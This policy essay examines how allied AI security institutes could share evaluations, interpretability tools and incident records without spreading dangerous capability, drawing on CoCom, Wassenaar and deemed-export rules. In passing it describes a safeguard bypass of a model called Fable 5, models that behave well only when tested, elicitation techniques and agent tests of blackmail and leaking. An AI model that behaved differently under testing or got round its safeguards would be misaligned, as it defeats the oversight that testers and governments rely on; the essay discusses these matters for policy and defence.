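# Sharing AI safety research among allies without sharing dangerous capabilities

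## What would be shared, with whom, and what must not leak

AI safety research is the study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how it fails, so that people can act before it does serious harm. The companies that build the systems do much of this work, and governments do some through AI security institutes, state bodies that test advanced models. Britain has had one, the AI Security Institute (AISI), since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

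Allied governments with AI safety institutes want to share methods for testing models, tools for reading what happens inside them, and records of what has gone wrong. Some of this material would also help someone build a more powerful system or use an existing one to do harm. The governments therefore need a line between safety and capability, but it is unclear whether anyone can draw it well enough to administer. Licensing officers in Ottawa and Tokyo would have to reach the same decision about the same test set while the test was still useful.

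### The three kinds of material

An evaluation is a test of a model, and its parts come apart. There are the questions or tasks, there is the harness (the software that puts the tasks to the model and records the results), and there are the techniques that testers use to get the model's best performance. Inspect, which AISI wrote and publishes as open-source software, is a harness, and it contains no dangerous question until a tester loads one. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, some of them in the United States, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. When the institutes' international network ran a pilot joint test, it used Inspect alongside Moonshot, a tool from Singapore, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

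An ally that adopts another's working test does not have to build it again, and the two can compare results. Two institutes can report different scores for the same model because one let it compute for longer or marked its answers more leniently. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists these settings and scoring rules among the main subjects of the network's first guide to good practice, which was finished in July 2026.

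Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A typical tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the numbers passing through a model as it works, to detect, for example, whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. This matters to an ally because a model may behave well only during a test, and a probe may give some evidence of why it behaved well, which a test score does not. The software for this work can be shared without sharing any particular model. Bucknall and colleagues cite NNsight, a code package for examining the internals of models whose weights are already public.

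Incident data are records of failures, such as a bypass of a model's safeguards. In June 2026, the American developer Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the US government such a bypass for its model Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and it turned up only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. An allied government whose agencies used Fable would have wanted that record the same day, if only to judge for itself how minor the problem was. But if the bypass had been serious, the same record would have served as instructions for getting round the safeguards.

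Public databases are a poor substitute for this kind of early warning. They rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, and so miss incidents that never became public. Countries would also need a common definition of an "AI incident" before they could combine their records.

### What has to stay behind

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are the clearest case of what must not leak. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards, without the developer watching. Most testing needs only access to a running model, so a government can usually refuse to share weights without giving up much. Interpretability research is the exception, because it requires access to the model's internals. Bucknall and colleagues think that the specific measures a developer uses to guard its weights must also stay confidential, but that countries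 could write common standards for guarding them.

Training methods are harder to withhold because some of them are also safety methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate more highly, which can make the model both better behaved and better at its tasks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) observes that the technique would instil Communist Party ideology as readily as American values. Interpretability research can also inform training and design. RAND mentions "a few cases" in which discoveries about a model's internals inspired more efficient architectures without improving safety. These cases don't establish a general pattern, but they are reason enough for officials not to approve sharing the whole field without review.

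Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and without them a test understates the danger. But a technique that raises a test score may also raise performance everywhere else. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since written that instruction into some reasoning models' system prompts. Bucknall and colleagues therefore treat elicitation as particularly sensitive. Yet nobody can interpret a colleague's result without knowing how much effort went into elicitation, and the network's own guide includes recommendations on it, so the institutes already publish some of what strict rules would keep private. Presumably they distinguish general advice from the specific technique that gets a specific dangerous performance out of a current model.

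Tests can also contain hazardous knowledge of their subject. To find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon, somebody has to write down a correct answer. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, combined with what it calls "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would withhold chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets, along with insights into jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). AISI's summary of the Canadian argument gives two reasons, misuse and contamination. A test question that gets into a model's training data no longer measures much, so contamination would be a reason to withhold material even among allies who trusted one another completely.

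### The parties

Developers hold nearly everything of interest: the weights, the training methods and the most complete records of failure. AISI has no legal power to make them hand over a model and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress. Developers have cooperated a good deal. Before Fable 5 launched, AISI joined the US government and private testers in attacking its safeguards, for thousands of hours in total.

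The institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

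Export-control authorities are the remaining party and have the least history in this field. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, is the main authority for goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Its officers decide who may send what abroad, but they do not test models, which is the institutes' job. Any working arrangement therefore requires each to understand some of the other's work.

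### The vocabulary of export control

A dual-use item has both a civilian or protective use and a military or harmful one. Governments put such items on a control list, an agreed list of goods, software and technical knowledge that nobody may export without an export licence. In September 2026 the European Commission added certain chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's list, to match decisions three international groupings made the year before (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026).

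An American company may also need a licence for something that is on no public list. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department may privately "inform" a company that it must have a licence for an activity that the department judges may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has done this by letter fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the exporting country. The law treats this as an export even though nothing has crossed a border. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exists because a person who works in a laboratory can easily learn its technical secrets. American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons are exempt. The rule would apply to a British researcher on secondment in Washington, so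 a controlled test set open on that researcher's screen would count as an export to Britain.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. The order treated citizens of close allies the same as citizens of rivals. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and identified the 2018 statute as the most likely legal basis, though this was an inference because the government had not published the order. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude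 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

Western governments have tried twice to run a common control list. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more had joined by 1953, including West Germany and Japan, and there were 17 at the end. CoCom aimed to keep strategic goods and technology from the Communist countries, and it had separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial items. It had no treaty behind it, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that a written understanding had ever existed and thought a "gentlemen's agreement" most likely. Decisions had to be unanimous, members had no legal obligation to follow them,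 and only national law could punish a firm that broke the rules. CoCom ended on 31 March 1994.

The Wassenaar Arrangement took over in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42. Its aim is broader and vaguer than its predecessor's. It promotes "transparency and greater responsibility" in transfers of conventional arms and dual-use technology, to prevent destabilising build-ups. It is not directed against any state, and Russia is a member. Members agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list by consensus, but each state alone decides whether to allow or refuse a transfer from its territory. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that the lists have no legal force until a member writes them into its own law. Wassenaar's membership also fits the network of AI institutes badly. The network includes Singapore and Kenya, which are not Wassenaar members, and does not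 include Russia. Singapore built one of the two tools in the network's pilot test, so an arrangement that admitted only Wassenaar members would shut out a contributor.

### Why allies are a different case from rivals

Rivals sometimes share safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety material can seldom be shared so safely. RAND therefore suggested that it might be safer to avoid technical matters with China and discuss risk-management protocols and incident reporting instead. Bucknall and colleagues, who set out four risks of cooperating with a rival, likewise found evaluations a more difficult area for cooperation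 than common protocols.

Allies have already gone well beyond that. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, before its release. This is partly because allies trust each other more, and partly because the harm is different. If a Chinese laboratory gains a few months from an American technique, that gain is the damage RAND has in mind, whereas the same gain by a British laboratory does little harm to American security unless the technique spreads further.

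American companies may still mind, because allies compete. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 that commercial rivalry influenced CoCom's decisions, and that a member without a product would block another's sale until it had the product too. National interests also play a part in the network of institutes. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, has said that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Access can also stop for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct, as when British testers lost early access to American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

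Allies also differ in how carefully they protect what they receive, and a shared test set is only as safe as the least careful institute that holds it. American executives in the 1970s were convinced that other CoCom members applied the export rules loosely. Their favourite example was a sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought had probably already helped Soviet efforts to make chips. The office also described the evidence for deliberate evasion as usually circumstantial or anecdotal, so the true rate of leakage is unclear. But suspicion was widespread, and the French denied being the worst offenders and pointed at Britain.

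American export controls are meant to apply even after the first recipient has the technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, a firm that receives controlled American technology and needs to show it to a temporary worker from another country must first obtain any licence required to send the technology to the worker's own country. An allied institute with an international staff would soon face this requirement if the material it received were controlled. The older rule for goods was similar. A French company that wanted to resell an item it had bought under an American licence had to apply to Washington as though it were an American company. French officials complained that this let the United States hold up their exports while its own firms sold through European subsidiaries.

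## Judging whether a piece of safety research adds dangerous capability

An official usually has to decide about one item, such as a test set or a few pages of advice on how to run it. The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identified in cooperation between rivals are more useful for this than a general view on whether AI safety research is dangerous, because the official can check the item against each risk.

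A piece of safety research may advance the frontier of AI capability for everyone, either because safer systems also tend to be more capable or because someone can repurpose the result. It may help the other party more than the country that shares it, through the findings or through the knowledge and computing power that partners gain during the work. It may expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, a study of how much AI could help attackers damage a country's digital infrastructure may have to describe that infrastructure in detail. Finally, joint work may give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides will use.

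Bucknall and colleagues applied these risks to four areas of work and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim someone has made, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Nobody learns how to build a better model from confirming that figure. But inspectors in a data centre may learn about its hardware and security, and a rival that helped design the checking method could build in a way to fake compliance. Protocols are written procedures that mostly codify what all the parties already know.

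Infrastructure includes shared software and shared computers, which have many uses. Bucknall and colleagues worry less about harnesses such as Inspect, noting that so much AI infrastructure already exists that a little more may make hardly any difference. They worry about evaluations because of elicitation techniques, and also because a good numerical test of a dangerous capability gives anyone trying to build that capability a way to measure progress.

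The paper does not conclude that rivals should avoid cooperating in the two harder areas. It also deliberately leaves out the benefits of cooperation in each area, so officials can use its framework to identify what could go wrong but not to decide whether to go ahead.

### What changes when the partner is an ally

The paper covers only rivals, and some of the risks change much more than others when the partner is an ally. Helping an ally matters mainly if the material spreads beyond that ally. The danger of advancing the frontier stays about the same, because a technique that spreads through the field will reach rivals whoever received it first. Governments that already exchange intelligence can more easily discuss secrets about weapons or infrastructure, though presumably not every pair of the network's ten members exchanges intelligence. An allied institute is unlikely to plant a backdoor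 on purpose, but an intruder in its systems might plant one without its knowledge.

The prospects for sharing evaluations therefore improve most. Evaluations are among the harder areas for rivals, but most are good candidates for sharing between allies, except elicitation techniques and tests that contain hazardous answers. Shared software also becomes easier. The case for a shared computing cluster improves less, because an intruder could enter through any member. Protocols were already easy between rivals. Verification remains feasible but is probably less urgent, because allies have fewer reasons to doubt each other's claims, though it would still help an institute that wanted proof that a partner had deleted a test set.

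### How safety work raises capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how large the side effect can be. People rank several answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the first model to produce answers the second one scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported the effect on GPT-3, a model from the American company OpenAI. The purpose was alignment, which here meant getting the model to act as its users intended. But people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred the trained one's answers about 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when the original model's prompt included worked examples.

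These preferences don't measure dangerous skill, and the small model presumably still knew less than the large one. Even so, anyone with the method could make a model useful in a way that a hundredfold increase in size had not. An official who read only the paper's stated purpose in 2022 would have missed that. An official who received the same paper today should approve it at once, because it has been public for more than four years.

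Other safety work raises capability only when someone repurposes it. RAND's example is a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which could also help train a model in those skills. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and an automatic way to mark attempts, and a well-made evaluation has both. A test's marking software therefore deserves as close a look as its questions. Two thousand hacking tasks that an expert must mark by hand are much less useful for training than two hundred that a program can mark in seconds.

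### Attempts to measure the overlap

It would help if officials could look up how far a given safety test overlaps with capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure this overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score.

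They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model.

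| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
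| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. They also found that argument alone did not reliably identify which ones. Two standard formulas for scoring calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations with capability of 95.5% and 20.1%, so the result depended more on the formula than on the property it was meant to measure.

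A licensing officer could easily misread these figures. They measure whether more capable models do better on a test, but the officer needs to know whether someone who obtained the test could do more harm. ETHICS has a very high correlation, yet a leaked set of questions about everyday morality would not help anyone build a weapon. The officer should handle the biosecurity test most carefully, even though it has the most negative figure in the table and Ren and colleagues considered tests of this kind generally safe from misuse as publicity. A low correlation also does not show that a benchmark is good, as they point out, since a test that produced random scores would have one too.

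The figures are more helpful when the item is a technique. Suppose an allied laboratory wants to share a training method and offers a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence that it is safety work. More capable models score higher on TruthfulQA, so the method may just be making the model more capable. The officer should ask how the method affects scores on ordinary capability tests before accepting it as safety work. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers of new safety evaluations publish the correlation with capability, and an application form could ask for it.

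Researchers can sometimes design a safety test so that it doesn't also measure general capability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether models would lie under pressure. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

More recent work gives reason to be wary of any single correlation. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. A test's format predicted its similarity to other tests better than its subject did. One example was BBQ, a widely used bias test. A typical question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model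 may pick the man, but so may a model that merely reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. When developers release a model, BBQ is often the only bias score they report.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests of agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. Across 21 models, more capable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Across an expanded group of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the true relationship might not have changed. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with eighteen. The study was small and exploratory, but it is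 hard to dispute that a correlation is specific to the models tested and the time of testing. Any form that requires the correlation should therefore also require the list of models.

### Whether the safeguard can be explained on its own

One check from nuclear history, which needs no statistics, is whether explaining a safeguard would also explain part of the weapon. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) studies the transfer of nuclear safety and security technology between states. The early permissive action links, which were in effect locks, passed this check, but more complex safety technology did not.

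The same check works quite well for sorting AI research. A bias test is like the early lock, because its makers can explain every question and score without telling the reader how to make a model more powerful. An elicitation recipe for breaking into computers is more like the later technology. It consists of prompts, software tools and repeated attempts. The instructions that make the test accurate would also make the attack work, so nobody can share the test without sharing the attack.

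Complexity need not rule out sharing if the two sides know each other well. RAND's account of the nuclear cases attributes the Soviet exchange in large part to earlier contact between experts. The lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. Allied institutes are better placed because some of their staff have already tested models together.

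In the Pakistani case, American policymakers also feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk. An ally could respond to a borrowed safety test in a similar way. A ministry that trusts the test may connect a model to the electricity grid a year earlier than it otherwise would. The test may still be worth sharing, but an official should subtract this effect from its expected benefit.

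### A calculation with illustrative numbers

Once an official has checked an item against the four risks, many cases will need no further work. If nobody can name a person who would gain from the item and say what that person would do with it, the official should share it. Where somebody can, the official has to compare the harm that the ally's use would prevent with the harm that a leak would add. The rule can be written as

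share if B > p × (H − H₀)

where B is the expected harm that the ally's use would prevent, and p is the extra chance, because of the sharing, that the item reaches someone who would misuse it. H is the harm that person could do with the item, and H₀ is the harm the same person could do without it.

The subtraction matters because a leak adds nothing if the thief already has the same information. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies similar reasoning to AI models. It describes the path to a harmful act as a ladder on which every attacker already has some of the rungs, and argues that evaluators should measure how a model changes that path. For a leaked document, the official should count only the rungs that the document adds.

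H₀ should include both public material and whatever the thief would soon have worked out alone. RAND partly accepts the argument that skilled Chinese researchers will find most American technical secrets sooner or later, but replies that a lead of even a few months could be important. The official can account for both points by counting only the harm done between the leak and the time when the thief would have worked out the same knowledge anyway.

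In the following example, an institute is deciding whether to give an ally two items. The first is an unpublished set of questions that tests whether models treat job applicants fairly. The second is a method for getting a current model to perform its best at finding and exploiting software flaws. All the numbers are invented and cover one year.

| | Bias test set | Elicitation recipe |
|---|---|---|
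| Chance that the ally's use prevents an incident | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of that incident | £2 million | £200 million |
| **Expected harm prevented (B)** | **£200,000** | **£10 million** |
| Extra chance of a leak (p) | 20% | 5% |
| Harm possible with the leaked item (H) | £100,000 | £1 billion |
| Harm possible without it (H₀) | £0 | £700 million |
| **Expected added harm, p × (H − H₀)** | **£20,000** | **£15 million** |

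The institute should share the bias test set. The only harm from a leak would be contamination, and replacing the questions would cost £100,000. Even if a leak were certain, that cost would be half the benefit, so the official needn't spend time on the ally's security. If the set turns out, like BBQ, to measure reasoning as much as bias, that would be a reason to doubt the benefit and perhaps to reduce the 10%, but it wouldn't change the leak calculation.

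The elicitation recipe narrowly fails. The break-even chance of a leak is £10 million divided by £300 million, or about 3.3%. If the ally agreed to keep the recipe on an isolated machine and show it to only five named people, and this reduced the chance to 2%, the expected added harm would fall to £6 million and the institute should share. The institute might also withhold the most specific steps and send the rest. A refusal should have an expiry date, because the answer can change over time. Suppose that six months later other researchers have published most of the technique, so that the harm possible without the recipe has risen to £900 million. The added harm is then £100 million, and a 5% chance of a leak gives an expected added harm of £5 million, which is less than the benefit if the benefit is still £10 million.

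Sharing with a whole network raises the chance of a leak faster than officials may expect. If nine partners each have a 5% chance of leaking the recipe, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. At 2% each, it is about 17%, which makes the expected added harm about £50 million, against a benefit of £90 million if every partner gains as much as the first. If eight of the nine are at 2% and the last is at 20%, adding that last partner raises the total chance from about 15% to 32%. This adds about £51 million in expected harm for £10 million of benefit, so the institute should share with the eight and leave out the ninth, at least until its security improves. An alliance that insists on treating all its members equally would have to choose between sharing with nobody and sharing with all nine, where the expected harm slightly exceeds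 the benefit.

Before anyone estimates the harms, ministers should decide whether an ally's commercial gain counts as one. An American officer who counted a British firm's progress as a harm could justify refusing to share almost any useful research, and the calculation would become a tool of trade policy. CoCom's members suspected one another of using export controls this way. It would be better to leave commercial gains out of the calculation and deal with commercial complaints separately.

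### The objection that these are guesses

Nobody has good data on how often AI institutes leak, or on how much damage a leaked recipe would do. The evidence on diversion under CoCom was still mostly anecdotal after nearly thirty years, and the institutes have existed for about three. If the true chance of a leak in the example could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the expected added harm of the recipe is between £3 million and £30 million, which is too wide a range to settle the decision. Officers in Ottawa and Tokyo could follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions. Worse, an officer who had already made up his mind could choose numbers to fit, and the result would look more scientific than a plain refusal.

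The numbers in such a calculation are guesses, but an officer who refuses without one is also guessing, and nobody else can see the guess. If officers record their estimates, a reviewer can find the one that decided the case. If Ottawa assumed a 2% chance of a leak and Tokyo 8%, the two can discuss the ally's security instead of arguing about whether the recipe is "sensitive". A reviewer can also compare an officer's estimates across many cases and notice if the officer always assumes a higher chance of a leak for French applicants. A rough guess is sometimes enough, as with the bias test set, where no plausible estimate of the chance of a leak would change the decision.

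The leak estimate will be the hardest part to review, because leaks are rare and some go undiscovered. An alliance could wait many years before it knew whether 5% was a sensible figure. After twelve months, a reviewer can more easily check whether the ally used the material, whether it found a fault, and how much of the technique had become public. I expect the question of use to be the most awkward, because an institute that asks for everything and uses little of it has been overstating the benefit.

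The objection holds for the most dangerous material. Suppose leaking a biological protocol would add £1 trillion of harm, while the benefit of sharing it were still £10 million. The break-even chance of a leak would be one in 100,000, and nobody can distinguish an institute with that level of risk from one with a risk of one in 1,000. Officials should withhold such material by rule and use the calculation only when a twofold or threefold error in an estimate would be harmful but tolerable.

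## Writing and updating the list of what stays controlled

Officials who withhold the most dangerous material by rule need a list of it that officers in ten countries will interpret the same way. CoCom kept such a list for 44 years. Its members found it easy to add items but very hard to remove them, except during a few years when political tensions eased.

### CoCom's lists and grades

CoCom's members argued mostly about the industrial list, which included computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. The munitions list and the atomic energy list, which covered reactors, their components and sources of fissile material, caused few disputes because the military purpose of their items was obvious.

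CoCom's industrial list had three grades. Members agreed not to sell List I items to a Communist country unless all of them approved an exception. They could sell List II items up to a fixed limit, set by value or number of units. They could sell List III items, but the seller's government had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom.

An AI list could borrow CoCom's first and third grades almost unchanged. A technique for getting a model to help with a biological weapon would belong in the first. A less dangerous technique could go in the third, open to any institute in the network that reported how it was used. The quantity limit doesn't work well for files, since anyone with one copy can make more. Limiting the number of named readers would come closer to what CoCom intended.

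CoCom never published its list, but some members published national lists that were almost identical. The American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy* pointed out that a reader could infer CoCom's industrial list by removing those items. An AI list would have to be mostly public because companies need to know what is controlled in order to comply. The institutes could keep the sensitive details, such as the tests that define a dangerous level of performance, in a private annex.

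Two researchers, Cupitt and McIntyre, used national lists and private interviews to estimate how many items were under embargo:

| Date | Items under embargo |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The list more than tripled in just over two years, during which the Korean War began. It shrank after the fighting stopped, as tension with the Soviet Union eased and European members pressed for more trade. The number of entries barely changed from the mid-1960s. The American government said in 1978 that most changes by then only updated the technical descriptions. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how strict the list was. An entry for computers above a certain speed, for example, covers more machines every year if nobody raises the speed.

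### How members reviewed an item

Members reviewed the whole list every three or four years. For the 1979 review, each government had to submit its proposals at least four months before it began, and counterproposals were preferably due 45 to 60 days beforehand. The members then circulated a draft of what they had agreed. Any two countries could together reopen an item. The list took effect 60 days after everyone accepted it. The process therefore took at least six months, not counting negotiation, and a test of a current AI model might be out of date by then.

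In the United States, groups of technical specialists assessed each item before the government took a position. They looked at who could make it in the United States, the other CoCom countries, neutral countries and the Communist countries. They also considered its military and civilian uses, how easily a buyer could substitute something else, how fast its performance was improving, and whether a buyer could reverse-engineer it (work out from a finished product how to make another). These groups tended to disband between reviews, so each new review started late.

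British officials used a shorter version. According to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, a defence ministry representative told an American delegation in 1990 that Britain asked its technical experts whether the technology was static, whether anyone could control it, and whether a buyer could get it from a country that did not control it.

The third question, which Americans called foreign availability, is the most useful for AI, because withholding public material from an ally protects nobody. Reverse engineering has a close equivalent in AI testing. A reader can learn very little about a technique from the test score it produced, but a full transcript contains the prompts word for word, so an institute that shares the transcript also shares the technique.

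### Why the list outgrew its members

CoCom's members argued for ten years over how powerful a computer had to be before they would deny it to the Soviet military. They settled the dispute in the mid-1980s by lifting controls on the less powerful machines. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a 1987 National Academies report by an American expert panel, judged that CoCom had become "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect", but attributed much of the remaining trouble to the list of controlled goods.

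The panel thought unanimity was right for adding an item, because a control works only if every supplier accepts it. But the same rule applied to removals, so one government could keep an item on the list after all the others had stopped believing it needed to be controlled. The others then had to profess support for the control, and might undermine it by enforcing it laxly. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, describe evidence from the 1980s that this had happened with "low end" items. The allies could not persuade the United States that these items no longer mattered, and did not enforce the controls.

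Officials in many member countries told the panel that the list was far longer than CoCom could manage. It spread their limited staff thinly across trivial and serious items, and gave companies a reason to take the whole system less seriously.

The panel suggested cutting the review cycle from four years to two. It also proposed a sunset clause for some less sensitive items. These would drop off the list at the next review unless members justified keeping them and agreed to do so. The panel also wanted some way to remove an item without unanimity.

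Members moved in this direction in January 1988, when they met at Versailles and agreed on a shorter list with stricter enforcement. Lachica and Browning (1988) reported in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* that the United States had already indicated it would let the Soviets buy most 16-bit microcomputers, such as the IBM PC XT, which was launched in 1983.

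The National Academies' later report, *Finding Common Ground* (1991), went further. It estimated that the West's technological lead over the Soviet Union had never averaged more than eight years. It therefore proposed that manufacturers register the date they first shipped a product that exceeded a controlled level of performance. Eight years after that date, everything at that level would come off the list unless the members voted unanimously to keep it, so a single government could no longer block removal.

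The same panel thought the American military and intelligence agencies had no reason to leave anything off the list, since they gave up nothing by adding an item. It suggested giving them a fixed budget of, say, 1,000 points to divide among groups of items. An agency that assigned 400 points to supercomputers would have fewer left for office workstations, and ministers could see which items it cared about most. AI institutes could adopt this quite easily. A security agency that wanted to restrict every kind of evaluation would have to show how much less it worried about bias tests than about biological ones.

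British officials opposed sunset clauses, telling the 1990 delegation that automatic removal was dangerous and that members should judge each item separately. They also wanted to keep the unanimity rule, because they thought only consensus treated every country's exporters equally. Their objection to sunset clauses is a good one for material that stays dangerous, such as a correct answer to a question about making a nerve agent, which will be as harmful in ten years as it is today. It is much weaker for a technique that gets the best performance out of one particular model, because the technique may be of little use once the developer has replaced that model. An AI list should have expiry dates only for techniques of that kind.

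### The cuts of 1990 and 1991

CoCom finally shortened its list as the Soviet threat receded. In May 1990 the White House proposed "higher fences around fewer goods", starting with the removal of 30 of the 120 categories on the industrial list. The following month CoCom's members accepted a British plan to replace the industrial list with a new "core list". They also deleted 30 items at once, according to the British government's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Tech Monitor reported the cut as 38 of 116 categories, which fits the 33% that the American government later gave.

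In May 1991 the members agreed on the core list, which halved the remaining controls. The White House (1991) attributed the change to a new strategic situation and to the spread of some technologies, which was making the old lists obsolete. Most of the computers that American companies exported no longer needed control. Earlier that month, a minister had told Parliament that 80 items would become 10 categories (Hansard, 1991). The categories were broad, so this was not an eightfold cut in controls.

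Technology had been spreading for years, and regular reviews had not kept up. CoCom made its two largest cuts to the list when relations with the Soviet Union improved. An AI alliance cannot count on relations with its rivals improving in time to shorten its own list.

### Controlling know-how instead of products

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by a task force advising the Pentagon, argued that governments were guarding the wrong things. It is usually called the Bucy report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors, and concluded that in all four industries a country gained most from learning how to design and manufacture, and comparatively little from buying the finished product.

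A buyer could rarely discover how a product's maker currently designed and built it by taking the product apart. Once the buyer's engineers had learned the process, however, they could make the product, improve it and go on to the next one. Releasing know-how was also irreversible, because a government can stop supplying spare parts for a machine but cannot make foreign engineers forget what they have learned.

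The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. Those near the top included turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, licences with extensive teaching, and technical exchanges with continuing contact. Sales of products without maintenance data ranked near the bottom, and trade exhibits came last. Because buyers learned more when suppliers taught them more actively, the task force wanted tight control of teaching and much less control of sales, except for products of direct military significance. It also distinguished small advances, which a country would soon make anyway, from "revolutionary" ones, which would lift it to a level it might not otherwise reach for years. The task force thought governments could often release the first kind but should refuse to release the second.

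Many of the task force's members were executives of companies that wanted to sell products abroad, so a finding that most product sales were harmless suited them. Congress still endorsed the recommendations in the Export Administration Act of 1979, as Wallerstein and Snyder recount. The allies were less convinced. Several told American researchers that their governments had no legal power to control the sale of know-how as opposed to equipment, and that nobody could separate a technology from its product. In 1990, French industrialists were still saying that France controlled only physical goods, and that controlling visits or telephone calls was difficult, if not impossible. The EU's regulation now also covers technology sent electronically.

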